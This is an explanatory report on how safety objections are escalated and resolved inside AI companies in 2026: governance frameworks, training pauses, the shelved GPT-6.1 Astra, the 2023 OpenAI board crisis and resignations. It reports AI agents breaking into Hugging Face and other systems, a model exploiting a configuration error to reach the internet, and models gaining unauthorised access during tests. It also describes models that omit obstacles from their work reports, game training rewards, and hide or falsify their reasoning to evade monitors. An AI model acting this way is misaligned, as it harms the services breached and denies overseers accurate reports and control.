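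When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. That decision can matter more than a later recommendation, because a model outside the framework doesn't need either report.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that sits above the chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* made the committee independent of management, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, as chair. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so it gets much of its information from the people whose decisions it reviews.

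Who sits on the board also matters. The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, reports that all but one of the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board oversees safety, also sit on the for-profit company's board. A director in both roles hears about a delay from both sides, but may find it harder to vote for an expensive one. For Europe, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing systemic risk under EU rules.

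| Step | Who decides | On what information | Does a refusal bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team leads | Both, by agreement | The test results themselves | Only while both accept it |
| Safety Advisory Group | The group, or its chair | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | No, it is advice |
| Leadership | The chief executive or a designee | The group's recommendation and reasons | Yes, unless the board reverses it |
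| Board | The directors, with help from the safety committee | Briefings, and any reports they demand | Yes |

None of these steps has a deadline in days. The framework has a "fast track" for urgent risks, in which the advisory group processes reports quickly and its chair coordinates with leadership.

These rules may not last much longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. In a November blog post, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it can advance from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This is weaker than the 2025 rules, under which the group assesses every covered deployment, but the wording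 of the finished rules may differ from the blog post.

### A veto over training runs

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety documentation for training runs call for several senior managers to review each safety case (the argument that a run is safe enough to continue). Under the guidelines, any one of them should be able to stop the run. The reviewers include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

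Before senior people see the safety case, another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and independently estimates the risk, and the team running the training has to respond. A second Chinese report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that the board's safety committee should have access to the safety case and that auditors should be able to check whether it holds up. The dissent report deals with one weakness of ordinary escalation, which is that senior people often see only a summary that the losing side would have written differently.

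Giving each reviewer a veto makes it more likely that someone stops a dangerous run, but also that someone stops a safe one. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound safety case. If they judge independently, at least one will stop a flawed run 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³) and a sound one 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). If all three had to agree before stopping a run, they would stop flawed runs only 12.5% of the time. In practice, all three read the same documents, so they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the gain from adding reviewers will be smaller than calculated here.

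The head of safety can veto frontier reinforcement learning runs but not product launches, which the 2025 framework leaves to the chief executive. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected them to change. The veto will be most seriously tested when the head of safety blocks a run that the chief executive badly wants, since the chief executive can usually replace the head of safety.

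### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and to letting staff anonymously report possible breaches to that officer. In February 2026, Anthropic widened the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help employees who are unsure and may hesitate to accuse a colleague.

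A report of this kind cannot block a decision, and it helps only if the company has broken a rule. An employee who thinks the rule itself is too weak, or that Anthropic followed it and reached the wrong answer, has no breach to report and has to persuade her managers instead.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under its February 2025 safety framework, internal councils review and approve the plan for dealing with any model that comes close to a dangerous level of ability. On paper, this gives them more power than an advisory role would. But the councils depend on the staff who assess the models, and they may hear fewer reasons to object if Google moves many of those staff into global affairs, as it planned to.

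### Why the default matters

None of these rules specify what happens to a launch while a dispute is unresolved. The launch may go ahead unless someone stops it, or wait until someone approves it, and this default can decide the outcome even if nobody changes their mind.

Suppose a month's delay would leave the product team 4 units worse off and the safety team 6 units better off. Delay is then the better choice for the company as a whole. If the default is to ship, the safety team has to offer the product team something worth at least 4 units to get the delay, such as a promise to review its next three features first or the loan of two engineers for a quarter. Any offer worth between 4 and 6 units leaves both teams better off.

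If the safety team has nothing to offer, the product ships and the company loses the difference of 2. A small team with a fixed budget and no control over anyone else's work is usually in this position. It can appeal to an executive, but that works only if the executive cares.

If the default is to hold the launch, the product team has to offer safeguards that the safety team values at 6, and it will do so only if it loses less by providing them than the 4 it would lose by waiting. Suppose it would lose 1 by adding the confirmation screen, and the screen would remove all of the danger that worried the safety team. The product team will build the screen and launch on time, which is better for both teams than a month's delay. If the default is to launch, the product team has no reason to look for the screen. The outcome for a team with nothing to trade therefore depends almost entirely on the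 default.

Holding every launch by default can be wasteful, though. Suppose a company has 10 launches a year and each delay loses the company 4 units of value. A delay is worth 6 units to the safety team for each of three launches, but only 1 for each of the other seven. If the teams can't trade, shipping by default misses three useful delays and loses 3 × 2 = 6, while holding by default imposes seven needless delays and loses 7 × 3 = 21. The hold default works well only if product teams can get harmless features released quickly, or if the company applies it only to its most dangerous models.

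Under OpenAI's framework, the company cannot deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development, and calls for a halt to development until the company has specified them. These requirements don't apply below "High", so the argument shifts to whether the model has reached that threshold. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule that out, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model.

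OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A product manager who can't win a dispute over her own model's safety might therefore win by arguing that a competitor's release justifies lower requirements.

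OpenAI has a strong default of pausing when an alarm is raised during training. If staff still disagree about a top-priority alert after 30 minutes, the decision is to pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar rule after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI reviewed each paused research job before letting it resume. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

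Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause. Under its first policy, as described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a safety researcher could have pointed to missing protections, and the burden of proof would have been on her colleagues. Anthropic now says that it remains "free to" pause whenever it considers that appropriate, so an employee who wants a pause has to convince the executives who make that decision.

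Staff with no other leverage can sometimes influence a decision by threatening to quit. In OpenAI's early years, executives discussed getting countries to compete to fund the company by making it seem dangerous not to. According to the New Yorker passages quoted by thezvi, they dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley, who was appalled by the plan, thought Sam Altman always gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Greg Brockman says he was never serious about the plan. An employee can use this threat only a few times, and it works best for people who are hard to replace.

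### When executives pass on the wrong answer

Escalation fails if the people at the top believe that someone below has already approved the plan. According to one disputed claim, OpenAI's board heard that safety panels had approved certain GPT-4 features when they had not. The claim fits a broader accusation by the directors who tried to remove Altman, who alleged that he had misrepresented facts and deceived them about safety protocols, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation.

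Such a mistake can happen innocently. An executive may hear that a panel discussed a feature without objecting and report that the panel approved it, or the panel may have approved an earlier version. Comparing the panel's written decisions with the minutes of the board meeting would show whether the statement was false, but not whether anyone knew it was. Directors could avoid the problem by getting decisions directly from the panel. OpenAI's 2025 framework makes this easier because it requires the company to document the advisory group's decisions and reasons, and lets employees request a summary. The board also has to know that there is something to ask about, and it did not know when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

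A second dispute concerned Altman's plan for a chip venture. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that he wanted $5 trillion to $7 trillion for it, and many OpenAI employees learned of the plan from the press. At an internal meeting, Altman insisted that the company had "looped in" its safety teams. Jan Leike sent him a message urging him not to falsely suggest that those teams had approved the plan, according to a passage quoted by thezvi.

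Altman and Leike could both have been right about the facts. A safety team has been looped in once it is told about a plan, even if it objects or hasn't had time to form a view. But colleagues at the meeting could easily have thought Altman meant that the team had approved the plan. Leike objected because the team would then share the blame for a plan it never approved, and would find it harder to oppose the plan later.

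Altman was promoting a plan to hugely increase the world's supply of chips, which a safety researcher might worry could speed up AI development everywhere. It isn't clear who could have refused the plan on safety grounds. OpenAI's current framework covers models and how the company deploys them, so a chip venture would still fall outside it. Leike could appeal only to Altman himself.

During OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft in 2019, Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI, gave chief executive Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand was to preserve a clause in the company's charter that would require OpenAI to stop competing with a rival and start helping it if that rival came closer to building AGI safely. Altman agreed, which appeared to settle the disagreement. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that it gave Microsoft the power to block any merger between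 OpenAI and such a rival.

According to the account thezvi quotes, Altman denied that the provision existed even after Amodei read it aloud, and Amodei had to get another colleague to confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, so he is hardly neutral, but the contract could confirm whether the provision was there. His experience suggests that someone who wins a concession from an executive should also read the final agreement, because a third party with more money at stake may have negotiated it away.

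### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors tried to settle their dispute with Altman by dismissing him. Ilya Sutskever had collected about 70 pages of Slack messages and other material about Altman's conduct, which he sent to fellow directors as disappearing messages. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors saw such documents as proof that they could not trust him with such an important technology.

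The New Yorker found an accumulation of alleged deceptions in the memos, but no single decisive document. If seven incidents were independent, nobody had selected them, and each was twice as likely with a dishonest executive as with an honest one, they would multiply the odds of dishonesty by 128 (2⁷). But someone who searches years of messages for contradictions will find some in almost any busy executive's record, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

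In a call after Altman's firing, directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman told the New Yorker that he didn't recall this. He also says he was at first prepared to accept his dismissal and that others fought it. But thezvi recounts that Altman set up what he called a "government-in-exile" at his house and spent more than 12 hours a day on calls.

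Nobody inside OpenAI had the formal authority to overrule the board, but if the staff had carried out their threat to quit, the directors would have been left in charge of a company with few employees. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Having already used their strongest power, the directors had no milder measure left to try. They might have done better to order a delay or demand the safety panels' records directly, though neither would have helped much if they no longer believed what the chief executive told them.

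In March 2024 OpenAI said an outside law firm's review had found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That is compatible with the directors' complaint, since directors can lose trust in an executive partly because of what he tells them about safety. thezvi argues that the new directors kept the review narrow by looking mainly for criminal conduct.

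Tech Brew notes that the review produced no written report. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received an oral briefing on it. A person with direct knowledge told the New Yorker that this was "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said that another review might be needed because of continuing questions about this one. A future board that faces a similar complaint will have to rely on what earlier directors remember hearing.

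## When safety objections stop a release or a training run

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each halted or delayed some work on safety grounds in 2026, and OpenAI did so three times between July and September.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Visible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face break-in, then doubts about Astra | Some frontier training, including the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | "Great cost and delays" to research |
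| OpenAI, September | A model in training gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Lost research time |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | The release | For good, with a successor 50 days later | No new flagship for its developer conference |
| Anthropic, summer | Models gained unauthorised access to real systems | Outside cyber evaluations and some training | Several weeks for the training | Unclear |
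| Meta, Muse model | Safety and security concerns | The release | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's chief executive has the final say on its releases, but the companies mostly announce these decisions as "we", so it is hard to tell who asked for a stop and who resisted. Mark Zuckerberg said the delay at Meta was for safety and security, but a chief executive's own explanation is weak evidence of what persuaded the company.

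### OpenAI's two training pauses

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI immediately paused research jobs that let its frontier models run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored some of this work under tighter limits.

In the following weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. By then it was also worried about cybersecurity, because on 7 August it had concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in that area. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers continued.

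OpenAI didn't put a dollar figure on the "great cost and delays". If a company spends $10 billion a year on research computing (an invented figure) and half of its computing capacity sits idle for two weeks, it wastes about $190 million. The real loss may be smaller, because other projects can use some of the free chips. Monitoring is an ongoing expense. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass that cost directly to customers, so for now OpenAI pays for it.

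In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every job in which a model used tools. It then made monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluation of that kind on its more capable models. Two employees had complained about poor monitoring months before the break-in, but OpenAI made this change only afterwards.

OpenAI acted faster the second time, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that let them escape, and engineers fixed the flaws. OpenAI now trains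 its frontier models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the judgement to OpenAI. Three weeks after the restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Their finding suggests that OpenAI's confidence was a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities remained, though it doesn't prove that the company restarted too early, since a large system always has some undiscovered flaws.

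OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a single job. Its "Control Room" system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. Researchers may be more willing to raise an alarm if it interrupts one experiment instead of stopping work for half the company.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released the original Astra on 3 September even though the model had crossed a written danger threshold. The company had said 27 days earlier that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the release, it had confirmed that Astra met the threshold and had added protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Sam Altman had wanted a wide release all along. In August he said it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity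 Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the model's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers had raised concerns. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company was also dissatisfied with how the model described its work to users, according to *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Mint, 2026).

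After the sycophancy episode of 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat behavioural faults like these as grounds for blocking a launch. But customers also want persistence, because a coding agent that gives up at the first error is useless, even though one that never gives up may look for a way around a restriction. The same test result could therefore have looked like an improvement to the product team and a fault to the safety team.

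OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a flagship model. But it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Technology executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, while their companies faced pressure to take responsibility for how people could abuse their models. Holding a model back may have helped OpenAI there, though the timing doesn't show that this was its motive.

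GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had criticized GPT-6.1's reporting too, so the researchers who objected may have got only part of the problem fixed. But the quoted comparison is with GPT-6, and the new model could still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved. Results for all three models on the same tests would show whether it is.

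### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic once pledged to pause training if it could not make its models adequately safe. That was a stronger written commitment than OpenAI's, but Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, months before these stops. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic's revised policy commits it to delaying development and deployment as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

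The new condition reflects the problem that rivals carry on when one company pauses alone. With a significant lead, Anthropic could pause and still be among the first to reach the next level of ability, with better safeguards. A rival also stepped in during a separate dispute that winter, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's models, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with models for classified networks.

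A promise with this condition is weakest in a close race, when no company has a significant lead. Safety staff need it most then, because executives feel the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead, and it can't see the models its rivals keep in-house. On the other hand, executives might have broken or reinterpreted an unconditional pledge as soon as it hurt the business, and staff can at least plan around a narrower promise that the company intends to keep.

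OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to switch roles that August. While OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a new 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic maintained that its commitment to safety had not changed.

Yet Anthropic did stop some work. Its models, too, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during safety tests. Its 31 August post on alignment and security disclosed that it had halted outside organisations' cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It later tightened its evaluation rules and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). It also delayed the pretraining of a recent model to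 allow time to improve security. A company evidently doesn't need a formal pledge to make short, partial stops. Whether the old pledge would have forced a longer stop depends on how Anthropic would have judged its own safeguards.

A company may leave a model unreleased for reasons other than a safety objection. Anthropic's staff use a model called Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, but the company has no plans to sell it. Anthropic describes it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Counting such models as safety stops would overstate how often safety objections succeed.

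### Why these objections succeeded

The Hugging Face break-in is the most convincing explanation for OpenAI's first pause, because OpenAI had heard a similar warning beforehand and had not slowed down. But an incident both embarrasses the company publicly and gives executives new evidence that the risk is real. The September pause helps separate these effects because, by OpenAI's count of 11 days, it began on about the day the company noticed the problem, before the public could react. OpenAI was already under scrutiny, though, so publicity may still have mattered.

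Anthropic's case shows that companies can respond differently to this kind of incident. Its models had also broken into real systems, but it stopped particular tests and training environments and saw no need for a pause on its most capable models. The comparison is rough because the two companies' incidents differed in scale and cause.

Fear of lawsuits is a plausible motive for these stops, but it is hard to trace. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them that suffered damage might sue. California sued OpenAI in November, after all three of the company's stops, so that suit can't have caused them, though executives may have expected something like it. Legal advice is normally confidential, and a company that stops work because its lawyers advised it to has a strong incentive to say that it acted for safety.

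A sympathetic executive is probably necessary, since executives can overrule everyone except the board, but having one doesn't explain why objections succeeded in one month and failed in another. Altman ran OpenAI both when executives put the test schedule first and when it paused, and Dario Amodei ran Anthropic both when it had its pledge and when it dropped it. The incidents may have worked mainly by changing executives' minds. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

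Bad safety test results have stopped some releases but not others. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in internal tests and was never released. The original Astra crossed the most serious threshold in OpenAI's rulebook, but customers had it within a month. One difference is that the danger with the original Astra was misuse, which OpenAI could guard against. It is much harder to guard against a model that exceeds its instructions while working for an honest customer, so OpenAI had more reason to retrain GPT-6.1 Astra.

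The stops also disrupted the companies fairly little. None of them took a product away from paying customers, and engineers could fix each problem, for example by closing a security flaw or training a better version. An executive can accept a two-week pause without conceding that the company's whole plan is mistaken. Most of the harm would have fallen on the companies themselves or on other businesses able to complain. None of these stops concerned emotional dependence or sexual content.

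These cases can't show how much each cause mattered, because they leave out the objections that failed. Suppose that five of six stops followed an incident (all the figures here are invented). That could happen whether or not objections were more likely to succeed after an incident. If staff had raised 10 serious objections after incidents and 50 at other times, the success rate would have been 50% after incidents and 2% at other times. If they had raised 50 after incidents and 10 at other times, it would have been 10% in both cases.

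OpenAI's three stops aren't independent of one another either, because the same executives made them within about ten weeks, under the same scrutiny. Fortune (2026) also attributes the pauses partly to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs. Still, the cases show that a safety objection can halt expensive work at a leading company, which someone who had followed only the launches of 2023 and 2024 might have doubted.

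### The dispute over unreleased models

By November, some employees wanted much more than a pause. Mills's 24 November report for Axios drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more capable than anything on sale and difficult, "if not impossible", to control in internal tests.

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the report at length, lists the two technical problems behind the alarm. More capable models are better at gaming their training rewards, including by bypassing safety restrictions when that earns a higher score. The most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. One researcher feared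 that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

If that researcher is right, passing a safety test becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve, since a deceptive model and a safe one could get the same score. The power to block a launch based on test results would then be less useful to a safety team that had won it.

Some staff take a position between colleagues who expect to solve the control problem and those who want training to stop. They propose keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling access through products for business, science or mathematics, which would preserve some of the revenue. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the danger.

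The most worried researchers consider even in-house testing of such models profoundly risky, and Anthropic agrees in its reply that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Those researchers see the danger as a reason not to train the model, while Anthropic says only that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. In its 18 November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had already cited its training pauses and the GPT-6.1 delay, and said that safety cases slow releases in return for more confidence. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT on 23 November. Both models are separate from the unreleased ones in dispute. Exame notes that neither company had announced a general halt.

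Outsiders can't check how uncontrollable the unreleased models are because they can't inspect them, but part of the claim about their ability has support. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Anthropic's model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. Exame reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean and its library Mathlib said they had verified the proof. A correct proof isn't evidence of whether the model obeys its limits, but it shows what a company would give up by shelving such a model completely, and why researchers might want to keep using it in-house.

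Sceptics also accuse the companies of trying to use their disclosures about rogue AI to shut competitors out of the market. That motive might explain why executives talk about danger in public, but it explains less well why unnamed employees say those same executives underestimate it.

The argument broke out days after Anthropic's record $94 billion initial public offering. OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors expect a steady supply of better models, as Inc. Russia points out, and delays can send customers to a rival. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in early trading on the day the Axios report appeared, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too ...*. Nothing shows that the report caused the fall, but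 a listed company's executives will see the share price move within hours of any bad news and may wait years to see the benefit of a delay.

A stock market listing can also strengthen the safety side a little. Anthropic's prospectus named "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to investors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are ...*. The warning will make it harder for the company to tell its staff that the subject is far-fetched. But it doesn't oblige the company to pause anything, and it also protects Anthropic from later shareholder claims that it hid the danger.

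The employees who want training to stop want it halted until researchers can control much smarter models, which none of the 2026 stops did. Such a halt has no finish date, and no engineer can say what repair would end it. Pachocki came closest to their position on 22 November, when he proposed "common limits" for the industry, with progress beyond them depending on how well the companies understand their models' behaviour. Altman said he hoped the field could agree on such limits, but the companies have no binding agreement. Amodei, who also wants to slow down, had written in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

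## Leaving, and taking the dispute outside

Someone who has lost an argument inside an AI company can keep arguing or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). An employee who resigns and issues a public warning uses both.

Hirschman argued that the possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more closely to people who could leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics. He also noticed that leaving doesn't always free people from the problem. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among the people the public school educates. Similarly, a researcher who quits because she thinks AI could kill everyone is in as much danger as before, so she has a reason to keep arguing from outside.

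### When a threat to leave works

Suppose a senior researcher threatens to quit unless her team gets chips worth $1 million, and losing her would cost the company $5 million in hiring and delayed work (all figures here are invented). The company gains by giving in if there is more than a 20% chance that she means it, since 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million. If she instead demands a launch delay that would cost $20 million, executives who consider only the money will refuse even if they are certain she will quit. Losing ten such researchers could cost the company $50 million, so if they made the threat together, more than a 40% chance that they all mean it would justify the delay. Executives may still refuse because they fear inviting more threats.

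A threat to resign is more credible if the employee has somewhere to go. Safety researchers often do, because rival labs want to hire them. Jan Leike left OpenAI and within weeks joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded after what Scripps News describes as concerns about governance. Executives can expect an employee to stay if she thinks someone worse would replace her, which makes her threat less credible.

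The most successful threat to quit at OpenAI brought Sam Altman back in November 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at the company, says three of the directors who lost their seats were focused on AGI safety. The ability to leave gives bargaining power to employees who are hard to replace, whatever their views, and in that dispute most of them wanted Altman back.

Employees who carry out a threat to resign lose that leverage, and they leave the remaining objectors more outnumbered. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers object to its plans and 15 of them resign, the objectors' share falls from 30% to about 18% (15 of 85). Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when, by Kokotajlo's count, the staff working on AGI safety fell from about 30 to 16. He told Goldman that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He also warned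 that the majority's opinion shapes what employees consider reasonable, which makes objecting harder for those who remain.

The count comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, and leaves out people who worked on the safety of current models. He also couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. Even if some people left for better jobs, they were no longer at OpenAI to raise objections.

### Four departures

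| Who left | Job | Main objection | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | OpenAI was getting close to AGI and wasn't ready | It was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment | Products had come before safety | It promised rigorous testing and more safety research |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of Safeguards Research | Values were hard to live up to in practice | It thanked him and said he was not head of safety |
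| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Companies were racing towards self-improving AI | It did not immediately comment |

Leike had raised his objections inside OpenAI for a long time before he resigned. He wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His best-known complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had been short of compute. That claim was easier to check than most in resignation posts, and other people later supported it.

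Sharma's letter was much vaguer. He warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". He didn't say which actions he meant or exactly why he was leaving. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he had not been in charge of its broader safeguards, which limits how much he could have known about other teams. That statement doesn't address his remark about values, but without an example the company had little to respond to. Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI the same week was easier to assess because she objected to a specific product decision, the introduction of advertising.

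Coxon had worked on making models more capable. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on The Wall Street Journal. After four months he concluded that, without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that is better than humans at most tasks. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

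He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore evidence of his fears, and of what his colleagues say privately, more than of any particular lapse. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

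Some of Coxon's colleagues responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both men still worked at Anthropic, so at least some senior staff felt able to say this under their own names.

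More than 100 million people viewed Coxon's post within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted. He adds that a claim can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Leike's post, which described a dispute he had taken part in, got about a sixteenth of Coxon's audience.

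### What speaking costs

AI companies pay employees partly in shares, which typically vest, or become theirs, over several years. People who leave early usually lose their unvested shares. In May 2024 Vox reported that, under OpenAI's exit papers, departing staff could also lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a lasting promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

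Suppose an employee has $10 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested ones (invented figures). If she leaves, she loses the unvested shares whether or not she criticises the company. Under terms like OpenAI's, she could also lose the vested shares if she doesn't sign a non-disparagement agreement, so staying free to criticise could cost her $10 million.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But the threat could have kept people quiet without the company ever carrying it out. OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the terms. By early June it had said it was removing some of the more onerous language from its agreements, Platformer reported. Staff still have to protect confidential information, and that April OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for leaking.

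Large shareholdings can discourage criticism without any such clause. In September 2026 Anthropic was reportedly heading for a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee with a thousandth of one percent of the company would own shares worth nearly $20 million. If some of them haven't vested, she has a reason to wait until they do. A public warning that lowers the share price would also reduce the value of any vested shares she still holds.

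Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He told Mills he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which counters the suspicion that warnings about AI are a form of marketing. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

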